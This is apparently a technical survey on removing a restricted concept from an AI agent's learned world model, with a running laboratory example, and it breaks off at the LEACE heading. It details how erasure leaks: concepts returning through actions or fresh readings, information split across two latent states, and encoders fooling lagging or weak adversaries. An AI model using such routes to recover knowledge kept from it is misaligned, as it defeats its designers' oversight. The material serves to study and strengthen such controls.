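# Removing restricted concepts from learned world models, and how they leak back

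## World models and what it means to remove a concept from one

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what will happen next in an environment, usually given an agent's actions. With a good enough world model, the agent can try out actions in simulation before taking them. Concept erasure, which comes mostly from research on language models, changes a network's internal representations so that a classifier can no longer predict a labelled property, such as a writer's gender, from them. One proposal for keeping an AI system away from an area of knowledge is to erase the corresponding concept from its world model, so that the agent neither uses the concept nor has a reason to explore it.

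The running example is an invented laboratory simulation. An agent heats, dilutes or scans samples, and after each action it receives an instrument reading x. Each sample has a restricted property c, equal to +1 or −1, which the agent is not supposed to study, and a permitted measurement u, such as its density. Both c and u affect x.

An agent with a curiosity reward is rewarded for learning what its world model could not yet predict, so in this laboratory it would be rewarded for learning about c. If the designers compute the reward from a state that contains no information about c, learning about c should bring no reward.

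### Inside a world model

The survey *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical world model as having an encoder that compresses raw sensor data into a latent code, a dynamics module that predicts how an action changes the code, and a decoder that reconstructs the observation or some task signal. A well-known example is DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning agent that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues ran on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023). At each time step t, its world model does the following:

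1. A recurrent network updates the memory, or recurrent state: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), where a is the action.
2. The encoder takes the new reading xₜ together with hₜ and outputs a probability distribution, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ). The model samples the stochastic latent zₜ from it.
3. The transition predictor, p(ẑₜ | hₜ), guesses zₜ from memory alone, without the reading.
4. Three output networks work from hₜ and zₜ jointly. The decoder reconstructs the reading, the reward head predicts the reward, and the last one predicts whether the episode continues.

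The pair sₜ = (hₜ, zₜ) is the latent state. In the laboratory, hₜ might hold how the sample responded to heat two steps ago, and zₜ might hold the new information from the latest scan.

Training reduces the output networks' errors and brings the encoder's distribution and the transition predictor's prediction closer together. It mainly adjusts the prediction, whose loss has weight 1, while the loss that makes the encoder more predictable has weight 0.1. Once the predictions are good, the model can run without new readings. It starts from a latent state encoded from real readings. At each step, a policy network picks an action, the recurrent network updates h, the transition predictor supplies ẑ in place of the encoder's z, and the reward head predicts the reward. Repeating these steps produces an imagined rollout. DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined rollouts with a prediction horizon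 of 16 steps, and the policy then chooses actions without looking ahead. The newer Dreamer 4, introduced in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), uses a transformer as its dynamics model and a separately trained compressor for video frames, but it still trains its policy on imagined experience.

Training a world model to reconstruct its observations works against removing c. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes Dreamer's pixel loss as requiring all information about the observation to pass through the model's hidden state. If c changes the instrument reading even slightly, the decoder's error is lower when sₜ carries c, so training favors keeping c in sₜ.

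*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) has neither a decoder nor a reward head. Its encoder maps each image to an embedding of 192 numbers, and its predictor uses the current embedding and action to predict the next embedding. The main loss is the squared distance between this prediction and the embedding the encoder produces one step later, ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖². The encoder could minimise this loss by mapping every image to the same point, so a second term pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. To plan, the system encodes an image of the goal, predicts the outcomes of candidate action sequences, and searches for the sequence whose final predicted embedding is closest to the goal's. It carries out the first few actions, then plans again.

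The evidence so far suggests that a model doesn't reliably drop information it doesn't need, even when it isn't trained to reconstruct its input. Maes and colleagues trained a decoder on LeWorldModel's embeddings purely as a diagnostic, and it recovered the visual scene, although predicted frames lost some finer details, such as the angle of a robot's gripper. They also trained small networks to predict physical quantities from the embeddings. In a task where the agent pushes a block, a linear predictor's estimates of the block's angle correlated with the truth at 0.902, and a nonlinear predictor's at 0.990, even though LeWorldModel had never been given labels for block angle. In the laboratory, withholding the labels for c would probably not keep c out of the model.

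Embedding prediction can also discard information that matters. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers two actions that lead from the same state to visibly different outcomes. If the encoder gives both outcomes the same embedding, a predictor that outputs that embedding has zero error on both, even though the embedding no longer distinguishes them. The paper adds a loss for predicting the action from two consecutive embeddings. In the block-pushing task with 24 visual appearances, this raised planning success from 9.1% to 77.2%.

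Low prediction error therefore cannot show whether c is present or absent, so researchers have to measure c separately. The remedy, a loss that rewards recovering the action, could work against erasure. If one reagent reliably turns samples into c = +1 and another into c = −1, that loss would also reward keeping c. This is an extrapolation, since Shi and colleagues were not trying to erase anything.

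### Measuring what is left

Leakage is information about c that someone can still recover after erasure. Researchers usually measure it with a post-hoc probe. They freeze the finished model, collect latent states from samples with known c, train a new classifier to predict c from those states, and test it on held-out samples.

A probe's score means little without the chance level, the score of the best constant guess. With equal numbers of +1 and −1 samples, chance accuracy is 50%. If 80% of samples have c = −1, always guessing −1 is right 80% of the time, so a probe with 82% accuracy is only slightly better than chance. Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random +1 sample above a random −1 sample. Its chance level is 0.5 whatever the class proportions.

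Mutual information gives a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of probe. It is the drop in uncertainty about c once the latent state is known:

I(c; s) = H(c) − H(c | s),

where H is entropy, in bits. For balanced c, H(c) is 1 bit. I(c; s) is zero exactly when c and s are statistically independent, and it reaches 1 bit when s settles c completely. A probe gives a lower bound. If it gets 75% of balanced samples right, the state must hold at least 0.19 bits about c. A probe at chance gives no corresponding upper bound, because a better probe may exist.

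*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to a reader who cannot decrypt them. The paper therefore defines information relative to a family of predictors, as how much better the best predictor in the family does than a constant guess. Guardedness means that no predictor in the family beats a constant guess, so its strength depends on the family chosen.

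For linear guardedness, the family is all functions of the form b + Wx, where x now stands for the representation. *LEACE* (2023) defines a representation as linearly guarding a concept when no such function predicts the concept with lower expected loss than a constant does, under any convex loss. This is equivalent to the average representation being the same for every value of the concept. In the laboratory, the +1 and −1 samples must therefore have the same mean latent state.

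That equivalence can mislead testers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that once the means match on a dataset, a linear probe fitted to optimality on the same data with a strictly convex loss outputs a constant score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 by construction. Reporting that 0.5 as a test of the erasure is close to circular. Held-out data and nonlinear probes are more informative.

Nonlinear guardedness allows predictors of any form, so it requires I(c; s) = 0. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) defines perfect nonlinear guardedness to also require that the erased representation keep as much information about the original as any representation independent of the concept can. Without a condition like this, an encoder that outputs only zeros would pass.

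Simai and colleagues use a setup that closely matches the laboratory. They write the original representation as X = f(U, C), where C is the concept and U is everything else. They assume that f never maps two different pairs to the same X and that U and C are independent. Under those assumptions, an ideal eraser loses no information about U. If u and c are correlated, say because dense samples mostly have c = +1, then u reveals something about c, and no eraser can remove all information about c while keeping all information about u. Simai and colleagues call the independence assumption idealised. In their simulations, small departures from it caused small losses.

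### What independence protects

Full independence is worth wanting because later computation cannot undo it. Let y be anything computed from the latent state s, perhaps with the help of random noise that has nothing to do with c. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, which splits the information that s and y jointly hold about c in two ways:

I(c; s) + I(c; y | s) = I(c; y) + I(c; s | y).

Once s is known, y adds no information about c, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(c; y) ≤ I(c; s), which is the data-processing inequality. If I(c; s) = 0, then I(c; y) = 0.

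This is a strong result for the laboratory. If sₜ is independent of c, then so are the decoder's reconstruction, the predicted reward, the policy's chosen action and any imagined rollout that starts from sₜ, however large the networks are. The rollout is independent of c because each of its steps uses only the previous imagined state, an action chosen from that state, and random sampling.

Linear guardedness gives no such protection. Take a latent coordinate whose sign is random and whose size is 1 when c = −1 and 2 when c = +1. Its mean is zero for both kinds of sample, so a linear probe on it fails. But if the next layer squares it, the result is 1 or 4, and a linear probe can read c perfectly. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that even the step from a linear layer to a predicted class can leak the concept. It proves that a two-class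 linear classifier on guarded data cannot leak a binary concept, under a simplifying assumption about the classifier's form, but for more classes it constructs data on which the predicted labels alone recover the concept almost completely.

Even when s is fully independent of c, that independence extends only to outputs computed from s alone. A decoder that receives c as a separate input can restore the concept, and the method of Simai and colleagues relies on this. Their decoder rebuilds the original from the erased representation and a concept label, and switching the label produces the same item with the other concept value.

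World models receive information through several inputs, and a removed concept can return through any of them. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, its encoder receives a fresh reading at every step, so erasing c at step t does not keep it out at step t + 1. Actions enter through a separate input. In *Policy-shaped prediction*, Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024) trained DreamerV3's image encoder against a small network trained to predict the agent's previous action from the image embedding. They did this to save capacity, since the recurrent network already receives that action directly. By design, the latent state still contained information about the action, which now arrived by one route instead of two. In the laboratory, removing c from the scans would likewise be incomplete if a reagent choice that reveals c still entered through the action input.

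A less obvious extra input is a second latent state. Suppose s₁ contains the result of a fair coin flip, v = ±1, and s₂ contains only the product v·c. Each state alone is independent of c, but a network that receives both can multiply them to recover c. Checking latent states one at a time would miss this leak, and a planner or a reward that compares two time steps could exploit it.

### Three different goals

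People use "removing" a concept for at least three things, and success at one does not carry over to the others.

Most erasure methods try to make c unreadable in a representation. *LEACE* edits hidden states and leaves the network's parameters unchanged. In the laboratory, the encoder would still compute c, and LEACE would remove it before anything downstream received the state. Anyone with access to the weights could disable that removal step. This may be acceptable for a curiosity reward, which only needs an input without c.

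Machine unlearning aims to remove c from the weights. He and Zhang (2026), in *ADE*, tried this on Dreamer models that had learned either a planted backdoor trigger or an outdated physical regime, such as the wrong friction or body mass. Their method edits the model's linear layers with closed-form formulas and no further training. It doesn't need access to the data worth keeping, because the developer stores summary statistics during the original training and later subtracts the contribution of the data to forget. Choosing what to forget is harder in a recurrent model, because a bad time step alters hₜ and through it every later state. He and Zhang therefore treat the rest of the episode as contaminated and recompute the hidden states from the last clean point. Across three simulated robots, their method did better than seven tuned alternatives on the original Dreamer.

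The third goal is never to train on c, by leaving the relevant data out from the beginning. This is the cleanest goal in principle, but an existing model would have to be completely retrained, which unlearning methods are designed to avoid. Leaving the data out also may not stop c from being readable in the latent state. Suppose the laboratory's model is trained only on samples with c = −1 and then shown a +1 sample whose scan looks different. The encoder may well produce a different latent state, and a probe could pick up the difference, even though the model would not have learned how +1 samples behave when heated.

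Which goal matters depends on the worry. A designer who wants a curiosity reward to ignore c needs to meet the first goal at every input the reward depends on. If the worry is that someone will restore the knowledge by training the model further, being unable to read c from the representation gives little assurance, and the relevant comparison is with a model that never had the knowledge.

### How close the evidence comes

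No published experiment appears to have erased a forbidden field of research from a scientific agent's world model. The closest evidence comes from three settings.

Most of the evidence on concept removal comes from language embeddings. In a typical experiment, researchers take a vector that a language model has computed from a person's biography, remove gender from it, and check whether a classifier can still predict the person's profession. The theorems about guardedness hold for any random vector, so they also apply to a world model's latent states. But the measured leakage rates don't transfer, because these experiments use one fixed vector per text, with no actions, memory, or later observations.

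Experiments in visual control use the right kind of network, but researchers have mostly removed distractions to help the agent perform its task. Hutson and colleagues, for example, suppressed a copy of the agent's own action, which is very different from hiding a fact about the world that the agent would benefit from knowing.

Machine unlearning comes closest in purpose, and He and Zhang applied it to a Dreamer model. They removed a trigger or a physical regime that someone could specify by listing time steps. A restricted area of science would be harder to specify this way. The erasure methods also need a value of c for each training example, and the laboratory has these values only because its inventor wrote them in.

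## Training a world model against an adversary that predicts the concept

If every training example is labelled with a value of c, designers can use those labels while training the world model. They train a second network, the adversary, to predict c from the latent state, and they adjust the encoder to make the adversary's predictions worse. Ganin and colleagues set out the standard algorithm in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2016). They had labelled data from one source, or domain, and wanted a classifier that would work on unlabelled data from another. Features that don't reveal the domain seemed more likely to work on both. In the laboratory, c takes the place of the domain.

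### Gradient reversal

The adversary receives the latent state s and outputs a probability D(c | s) for each value of c. Its loss, L_adv, is the average of −ln D(c | s) over the training examples. With balanced samples, an adversary that always outputs 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

A gradient reversal layer sits between the latent state and the adversary. It passes s through unchanged, but when the gradient travels back from the adversary, the layer multiplies it by −λ. One training step goes as follows:

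1. The world model encodes a batch of readings into latent states and computes its usual loss, L_wm.
2. The adversary predicts c from those states and computes L_adv.
3. The adversary's parameters move in the direction that lowers L_adv.
4. The parameters that produce the latent state move in the direction that lowers L_wm − λL_adv. The decoder and the reward head don't feed the adversary, so they only train on L_wm.

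Suppose the latent state is a single number s, and the adversary's probability for c = +1 is σ(2s), where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). A +1 sample at s = 0.5 gets a probability of 0.73. The gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to s is −0.54, so ordinary gradient descent would increase s and make the sample easier to classify. With the gradient reversed and scaled by λ = 0.46, the encoder receives +0.25 instead and moves s down. A −1 sample at s = −0.5 moves up by the same amount, so the two groups get closer.

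If the adversary were an optimal predictor, L_adv would equal H(c | s), the uncertainty about c that remains once s is known. H(c) doesn't depend on the encoder, so minimising L_wm − λL_adv would then be the same as minimising L_wm + λI(c; s). λ would set the penalty per unit of information about c, and below some value of λ, keeping c would give a lower total loss than removing it. A real adversary is a network of limited size trained for a limited time, so the encoder is penalised only for the information that this particular network has learned to use.

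Early in training the adversary's gradients are mostly noise, so λ usually starts at zero and rises:

λ(p) = 2/(1 + exp(−10p)) − 1,

where p runs from 0 to 1. The value is 0.46 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.5. Li, François-Lavet and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, let p rise over the first million environment steps. Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *CLAW*, set p to the fraction of training completed and cap λ at 0.999. Their training lasts 100,000 steps, so λ reaches 0.46 at step 10,000 and 0.99 at the halfway point. The cap makes little difference, since the formula would otherwise end at 0.9999.

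Whether λ = 1 is strong or weak depends on the size of L_wm. A pixel loss sums errors over thousands of pixels and can be much larger than an adversary's loss. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, used adversary weights of 20,000 to 30,000 on robot-control tasks with 64-by-64 images, so that the adversarial term would match the reconstruction loss in magnitude. Without rescaling, the adversary might have almost no effect if the schedule above were used in a world model that reconstructs pixels.

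### Where the adversary attaches

The designer of a recurrent world model has to choose which vector the adversary receives. Hutson and colleagues gave theirs the image embedding, which is computed before the recurrent network, so training against it does not directly penalize concept information that the recurrent state computes later. Suppose c can be inferred only from how much a sample's reading changes after heating. No single scan reveals c, so an adversary on the embedding would stay at chance while the recurrent state hₜ recovered c by combining two scans.

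Attaching the adversary to zₜ leaves a similar gap. Because DreamerV3's encoder has access to hₜ and samples zₜ at random, it could split c across two steps as in the coin-flip example, with v in one latent and v·c in the next. An adversary that receives one latent at a time couldn't predict c better than chance, but the recurrent network receives both in turn and could store c in its memory. The architecture allows this solution, though whether training would produce it is an open question.

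The safest of these options is to attach the adversary to the pair sₜ = (hₜ, zₜ), because the decoder, the reward head and the policy all take that pair as input. The reversed gradient also travels back through the recurrent network to earlier latents, as far as the start of the training sequence. If the reward compares two latent states, the adversary would need to receive both.

### Splitting the world model in two

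Three papers on control used adversaries in ways relevant to the laboratory. None of them trained a post-hoc probe, so they provide more evidence about how well the agents performed than about what the agents' representations still contained.

Fu and colleagues wanted a Dreamer agent to cope with busy backgrounds. They had found that on a running task with a plain background, a world model half the usual size did nearly as well as one twice the usual size. With a complex background, performance was much worse but improved with model size, which suggested that the background was using up the model's capacity.

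Their method, Task Informed Abstractions or TIA, trains two recurrent world models side by side. The task model has state s⁺ and the distractor model has state s⁻. Each one decodes an image, and a learned mask M, with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, mixes the two:

ô = M ⊙ ô⁺ + (1 − M) ⊙ ô⁻,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The main reconstruction loss applies to the mixture, so only one of the models needs to get a given pixel right. The task model must also predict the reward from s⁺. The policy receives s⁺ alone, and its imagined rollouts use only the task model.

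The adversary predicts the reward from s⁻. Each training step first updates the adversary several times to improve its predictions, then updates the distractor model to make them worse. This is meant to keep the robot, whose movements determine the reward, out of the distractor model.

The split can fail in two ways. In the first, the distractor model reconstructs the whole image, the task model stops tracking the robot, and the policy behaves almost at random. Its rewards then become nearly random too, so the adversary has nothing useful to predict and the failure sustains itself. In the second, the distractor model captures nothing and the task model reconstructs everything, which makes the system effectively a smaller Dreamer. To prevent this second failure, Fu and colleagues gave the distractor model an extra loss for reconstructing the entire image by itself. Raising the weight on that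 loss makes the first failure more likely, while raising the adversary's weight makes it less likely. One pair of weights worked for all six Atari games they tried, but the robot tasks needed different settings.

With driving videos behind the robot, TIA's average return on Cheetah Run was 557, against 326 for Dreamer. Dreamer scored 876 with no video. TIA averaged 596 to Dreamer's 184 on Hopper Stand, and 625 to 520 on Walker Run. The runs varied a lot, and in tests at one million steps only the Hopper difference was significant at the 5% level. Fu and colleagues traced much of the variation to the large set of background videos. When they cut the set from 737 videos to 16 on Cheetah Run, returns varied less and TIA was still ahead.

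They plotted the adversary's loss during training as evidence that the distractor model carried no reward information. The loss stayed close to that of a predictor that always guesses the average reward, while the task model's reward loss was near its minimum. They concluded that the distractor's features were independent of the reward. That conclusion is too strong, because the plot only shows that one reward predictor failed, and the features had been trained to make that predictor fail.

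TIA also applies its adversary to the state that the policy never receives. No term in the objective penalises background information in s⁺, so that information leaves s⁺ only to the extent that the distractor model reconstructs the background instead.

For the laboratory, a designer would reverse this arrangement by training the adversary to predict c from the state the agent uses and letting the second model carry whatever else the decoder needs. This would ease the conflict between reconstruction and removal, since the decoder could get c from the second state. However, the second model would still encode c, so the design would hide c from the agent without unlearning it. None of these experiments tested this design.

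### Is the adversary to blame for TIA's instability?

*AD3* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) tested TIA with video backgrounds and with a harder distractor, a second robot of the same type that replayed recorded movements while the agent controlled the first. TIA beat Dreamer on three of the four tasks with video backgrounds, but its average return was lower than Dreamer's on all four with the second robot. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the returns with the second robot, over four training runs per method.

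| Task | Dreamer | TIA | AD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 540 ± 109 | 474 ± 251 | 653 ± 130 |
| Walker Run | 330 ± 51 | 264 ± 42 | 435 ± 85 |
| Finger Spin | 448 ± 44 | 352 ± 264 | 515 ± 228 |
| Hopper Hop | 92 ± 54 | 51 ± 53 | 99 ± 31 |

Wang and colleagues attribute TIA's large variance to its unstable extra losses. They report that the two models can swap roles, so that the distractor model ends up representing the controlled robot. They attribute this partly to the loss for reconstructing the entire image. With a video background, this loss depends mostly on how well the model draws the background, which covered 83% of the pixels in Fu and colleagues' version of Cheetah Run. When the distractor is a second robot about as large as the first, the loss does not push the distractor model toward representing one robot over the other.

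Wang and colleagues' own ablation complicates the case against the adversary, because it shows that giving the distractor model the wrong actions is enough to make the two models swap roles. AD3 also trains two world models, but without an adversarial loss. It infers an "implicit action" for the distractor, which encodes the changes between two frames that the agent's action doesn't account for, and feeds it to the distractor model. When Wang and colleagues replaced the implicit action with the agent's own action, as TIA does, the two models swapped roles. When they used the second robot's recorded actions, the separation was close to perfect.

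AD3's returns on Finger Spin also vary widely. Wang and colleagues were comparing TIA with their own method on scenes TIA wasn't designed for, so some of the gap may come from tuning. I think the comparison is good evidence that TIA is fragile, but much weaker evidence that adversarial losses in general destabilise world models.

### Removing backgrounds

Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, or DARL, is closer to Ganin and colleagues' original setting. Li and colleagues trained a model-free agent, which learns the value of actions directly and has no world model. The agent trained on each task with four still backgrounds. The encoder turned the image into 50 numbers, and an adversary with one hidden layer of 100 units was trained to identify the background from them. Gradient reversal trained the encoder to hide the background from the adversary.

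DARL did better than the baselines on all four tasks when tested on two backgrounds that the agent had never seen, with three runs per task. Li and colleagues also moved the trained agents to scenes with moving backgrounds. On Cheetah Run, DARL's return fell by 23.5% in the scene whose features were furthest from those seen in training. For the same agent trained without an adversary, return fell by 74.1% in the scene that was furthest by that agent's own features.

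The direct evidence that DARL removed the background from its features is weaker. Li and colleagues projected the features into two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for visualising high-dimensional data, and found that DARL's features for different backgrounds overlapped while the baseline's formed separate groups. The average feature vectors of different scenes were also closer together for DARL. But a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that exist in 50 dimensions, and matching averages only rules out linear predictors. Training a new classifier to predict the background from the frozen features would have been a better test.

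Removing a background is also easier than removing c. The background had no effect on the reward or on how the robot moved, so the encoder could drop it without losing anything useful. In the laboratory, c affects the instrument readings, so the world-model loss trains the encoder to keep c while the adversary trains it to remove c.

### Keeping future frames out of latent actions

CLAW, by Ayalew and colleagues, involves a real conflict of this kind. It trains a world model on videos that come without any record of the actions taken. One network compresses the change between two consecutive frames into a latent action, a vector of 32 numbers. The world model then predicts the second frame from the first frame and the latent action. The easiest way to make this prediction accurate is to encode the second frame itself in the latent action, but then the system learns nothing about actions.

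The adversary in this case is the world model itself, which uses the same weights in a second pass to predict the future frame from the latent action alone. A gradient reversal layer between the latent action and the world model reverses the gradient from this prediction, which pushes the latent action to drop whatever information helps it. This adversary is much larger than DARL's, and it needs no labels because the restricted concept is the next frame.

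CLAW's task results are mostly good. Agents that learned from its latent actions collected wood in 86.0% of episodes of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, against 80.5% for CoMo, the best rival method. For a real robot arm, Ayalew and colleagues trained the latent action network on videos of people, then used it to infer latent actions from recordings of the robot. Pretraining the robot's policy on these latent actions raised its average progress score over 20 trials from 0.65 to 0.85 on a pushing task, but only from 0.85 to 0.88 on a second task. CLAW did worse than another rival, AdaWorld, at planning how to press a blue button, with a success rate of 12.2% against 29.2%.

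In an ablation, Ayalew and colleagues set the reversed gradient to zero, so the second pass still trained the world model but no longer affected the latent actions. Planning success on a simulated pushing task fell from 63.7% to 17.0%.

They also measured leakage, though with a transfer test instead of a probe. They collected groups of eight transitions in which the same action had been taken, inferred a latent action from one transition, and used it to predict the next frame in each of the other seven scenes. If M_home is the prediction error in the original scene and M_away is the error in another, the score is

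(M_away − M_home) / (M_away + M_home),

averaged over the group. A latent action that works equally well everywhere scores 0, and one that simply stores the next frame scores 1. A second measure, in decibels, shows how much worse predictions get when a random latent action replaces the inferred one. A low value means that the world model mostly ignores its latent actions. Each cell below gives the result with the adversary first and without it second.

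| Environment | Planning success | Dependence on latent action (dB) | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 68.3% / 26.7% | 8.31 / 2.47 | 0.28 / 0.05 |
| Jumper | 63.3% / 35.0% | 9.07 / 4.18 | 0.48 / 0.31 |
| Climber | 60.0% / 38.3% | 5.83 / 4.30 | 0.51 / 0.42 |
| Ninja | 56.7% / 25.0% | 9.02 / 4.34 | 0.17 / 0.24 |

Without the adversary, the leakage score is lower in three of the four environments and slightly higher in Ninja. The world model also depends less on the latent action in all four, and much less even in Ninja. Ayalew and colleagues attribute the lower leakage to this weaker dependence, because moving a latent action to another scene makes little difference if the world model hardly uses it. That's plausible, particularly for Crafter. But the ablation then doesn't show the failure that the adversary was meant to prevent, since a latent action that copied the next frame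 should produce both strong dependence and high leakage. The adversary clearly helps planning in this system, though it is much less clear that it does so by removing information about future frames. Training a new network to predict the next frame from frozen latent actions would help to settle this.

Ayalew and colleagues also suggest that the penalty might remove too much. If an action determines nearly everything in the next frame, then a latent action that describes it accurately will also predict the frame, and the adversarial penalty will discourage that accuracy. They didn't see this happen, but they hadn't tested environments in which the agent controls the whole scene.

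### How the training goes wrong

The encoder is trained to raise the adversary's loss, which has no upper limit, but the goal is an adversary that predicts at chance. Suppose the adversary has learned to answer +1 whenever s is positive. The encoder can raise the loss well above the chance level of 0.69 by sending every +1 sample to a negative s and every −1 sample to a positive s. The adversary's accuracy falls to 0%, but s still determines c completely, so a new probe would learn the reversed rule and score 100%.

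The adversary will eventually learn the reversed rule as well, and the encoder can then switch back. A model with two numbers shows how this turns into a cycle. Let the encoder map each sample to s = a·c, and let the adversary's probability for +1 be σ(w·s). Anyone can read c from s unless a is exactly zero. The adversary's loss is ln(1 + e^(−wa)), and if both sides follow their gradients continuously, then

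dw/dt = a·σ(−wa),  da/dt = −λw·σ(−wa).

The two contributions to the rate of change of λw² + a² cancel, so this quantity stays constant. The pair (w, a) therefore moves around an ellipse centred on the origin without converging to it. The encoder erases c only for an instant, each time a changes sign. For half of each cycle, w and a have opposite signs and the adversary is wrong on every sample. If both sides update simultaneously in finite steps, the path spirals outwards. This example omits the world-model loss, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how a full system would behave.

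One remedy is to train the adversary more often than the encoder, as TIA does. If the samples also contain some random noise, and the adversary reaches its best w before each encoder update, then w always has the same sign as a, and every sufficiently small encoder update shrinks a. The extra updates take computing time, and they can put the adversary so far ahead of the encoder that it stops providing a useful gradient. The gradient with respect to the adversary's raw score has size 1 − D, where D is the probability the adversary assigns to the correct answer. The encoder therefore gets the weakest training signal when c is easiest to read. When D is 0.999, for example, the gradient is only 0.001.

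Li and colleagues tried a different loss, which in theory avoids both problems. It trains the encoder to make the adversary's output uniform, so the encoder is penalised as heavily when the adversary is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right. In the two-number model, this loss always moves a towards zero. In their experiments, though, it gave slightly lower returns on new backgrounds and slightly more variation between runs than gradient reversal. It was also slower, taking 30.3 seconds per training episode instead of 23.4, because the encoder and the adversary needed separate backward passes.

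Collapse is easier to spot. If λ is too large, the encoder can lower its total loss by giving every reading the same latent state. The adversary then performs at chance and I(c; s) really is zero, but the world model can no longer tell samples apart. The prediction loss shows this immediately, which is a good reason to report it next to the adversary's score.

A weak adversary is harder to notice because training looks successful. If c affects only the size of a coordinate whose sign is random, the best linear adversary can do no better than guessing, so the encoder gets no pressure to change. Even a large enough adversary can be out of date, and a curious agent makes this more likely because it keeps looking for situations the world model hasn't seen. If a new reagent makes c visible in a new way, the adversary has to learn the pattern before it can push the encoder to remove it, and in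 the meantime the agent can use c.

To check whether the adversary lagged behind the encoder, a tester can freeze the encoder and keep training the same adversary. If its loss on held-out samples then falls below chance level, it had been lagging. To check whether the adversary was too weak, the tester needs to train a new, preferably larger network from scratch on the frozen states. Elazar and Goldberg did this with text encoders, and their new classifiers recovered attributes that the training adversary could no longer predict.

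## Projecting out linear directions: INLP, R-LACE and LEACE

Training against an adversary can leave a concept almost perfectly readable. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) trained the language model BERT to predict people's professions from short biographies, using gradient reversal to hide the people's gender. The adversaries fell to near-chance accuracy during training, but new classifiers predicted gender from the finished representation with over 99% accuracy.

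The methods in this section edit the encoder's latent states without retraining the encoder. They remove the directions that let a linear classifier detect c. A nonlinear classifier may still detect c, but targeting only linear classifiers allows exact guarantees.

A latent state of two numbers is enough to compare the methods. Let x now stand for the latent state, with

x₁ = c + u,  x₂ = u + e,

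where u is the sample's density and e is random noise. All three variables are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance matrix of the state is Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and its cross-covariance with c is σ = (1, 0). On its own, x₂ contains no information about c.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It runs as a loop:

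1. Fit a linear classifier for c, with weight vector w.
2. Project every latent state onto the nullspace of w, which is the set of vectors with w·x = 0. This replaces x by x − w(w·x)/(w·w), and the classifier's score becomes the same for every sample.
3. Fit a new classifier to the projected states.
4. If it beats a guess of the majority class, go back to step 2 with the new w. Otherwise stop.

The projections combine into a single matrix P, which works on new states without labels for c. For a binary concept, each round removes one dimension.

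INLP removes more than it needs to in the two-number example. If u and e are Gaussian, the best linear classifier has w = (2, −1), which gives the score 2x₁ − x₂ = 2c + u − e and classifies 92% of samples correctly. It gives weight to x₂ only because subtracting x₂ cancels some of the density in x₁. After the first projection, the only combination left is x₁ + 2x₂ = c + 3u + 2e, from which a new classifier gets 61% right. The second round removes that too, so every state becomes zero. Dropping x₁ alone would have removed c and kept x₂.

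In larger spaces, INLP works but uses many dimensions. On GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns its directions from data, lowered accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "she" minus "he", lowered it only to 80.7%. On BERT representations of biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers, and accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

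Many of those rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) describes a single projection that removes the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. This projection prevented linear classification about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed words' nearest neighbours less, although INLP did better on one test of gender associations. In the two-number example, the group means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so this method removes only x₁.

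### R-LACE

R-LACE, from the 2022 paper by Ravfogel and colleagues, fixes the number of dimensions to remove, k, and searches for the best projection of that size. It treats the search as a game between a linear classifier with weights θ and a projection P:

min over θ, max over P:  Σₙ ℓ(cₙ, θ·Pxₙ).

Training adjusts the classifier to lower the prediction loss ℓ and the projection to raise it. This resembles adversarial training, except that the encoder stays fixed and the only permitted edit is an orthogonal projection that removes k dimensions.

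With squared error and k = 1, the exact solution to the game is to remove the direction of the cross-covariance σ, which sets x₁ to zero in the example. INLP instead removes the direction of the best predictor's weight vector, Σ⁻¹σ, which can point in a different direction when the coordinates are correlated.

Classification losses have no closed-form solution, so R-LACE alternates gradient steps on the classifier's parameters θ and the projection matrix P. The average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection, which makes the search difficult, so R-LACE searches a larger set called the Fantope, which contains all symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and a fixed trace. After each step on P, it moves the matrix back into this set. In the experiments, the final matrix was close to a true projection.

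On frozen BERT representations, removing one dimension with R-LACE cut accuracy at predicting gender from 99.3% to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the majority gender. Accuracy at predicting profession barely changed, from 79.1% to 78.9%. One round of INLP left gender accuracy at 99.0%. After 100 rounds, gender accuracy fell to 53.2%, but profession accuracy fell to 71.9%.

Removing a single dimension may not always be enough to remove a concept. *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, an informal comparison on image features, reports that R-LACE needed several dimensions per concept and often worked worse with 75,000 training iterations than with 10,000. A designer would probably have to tune both settings.

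### LEACE

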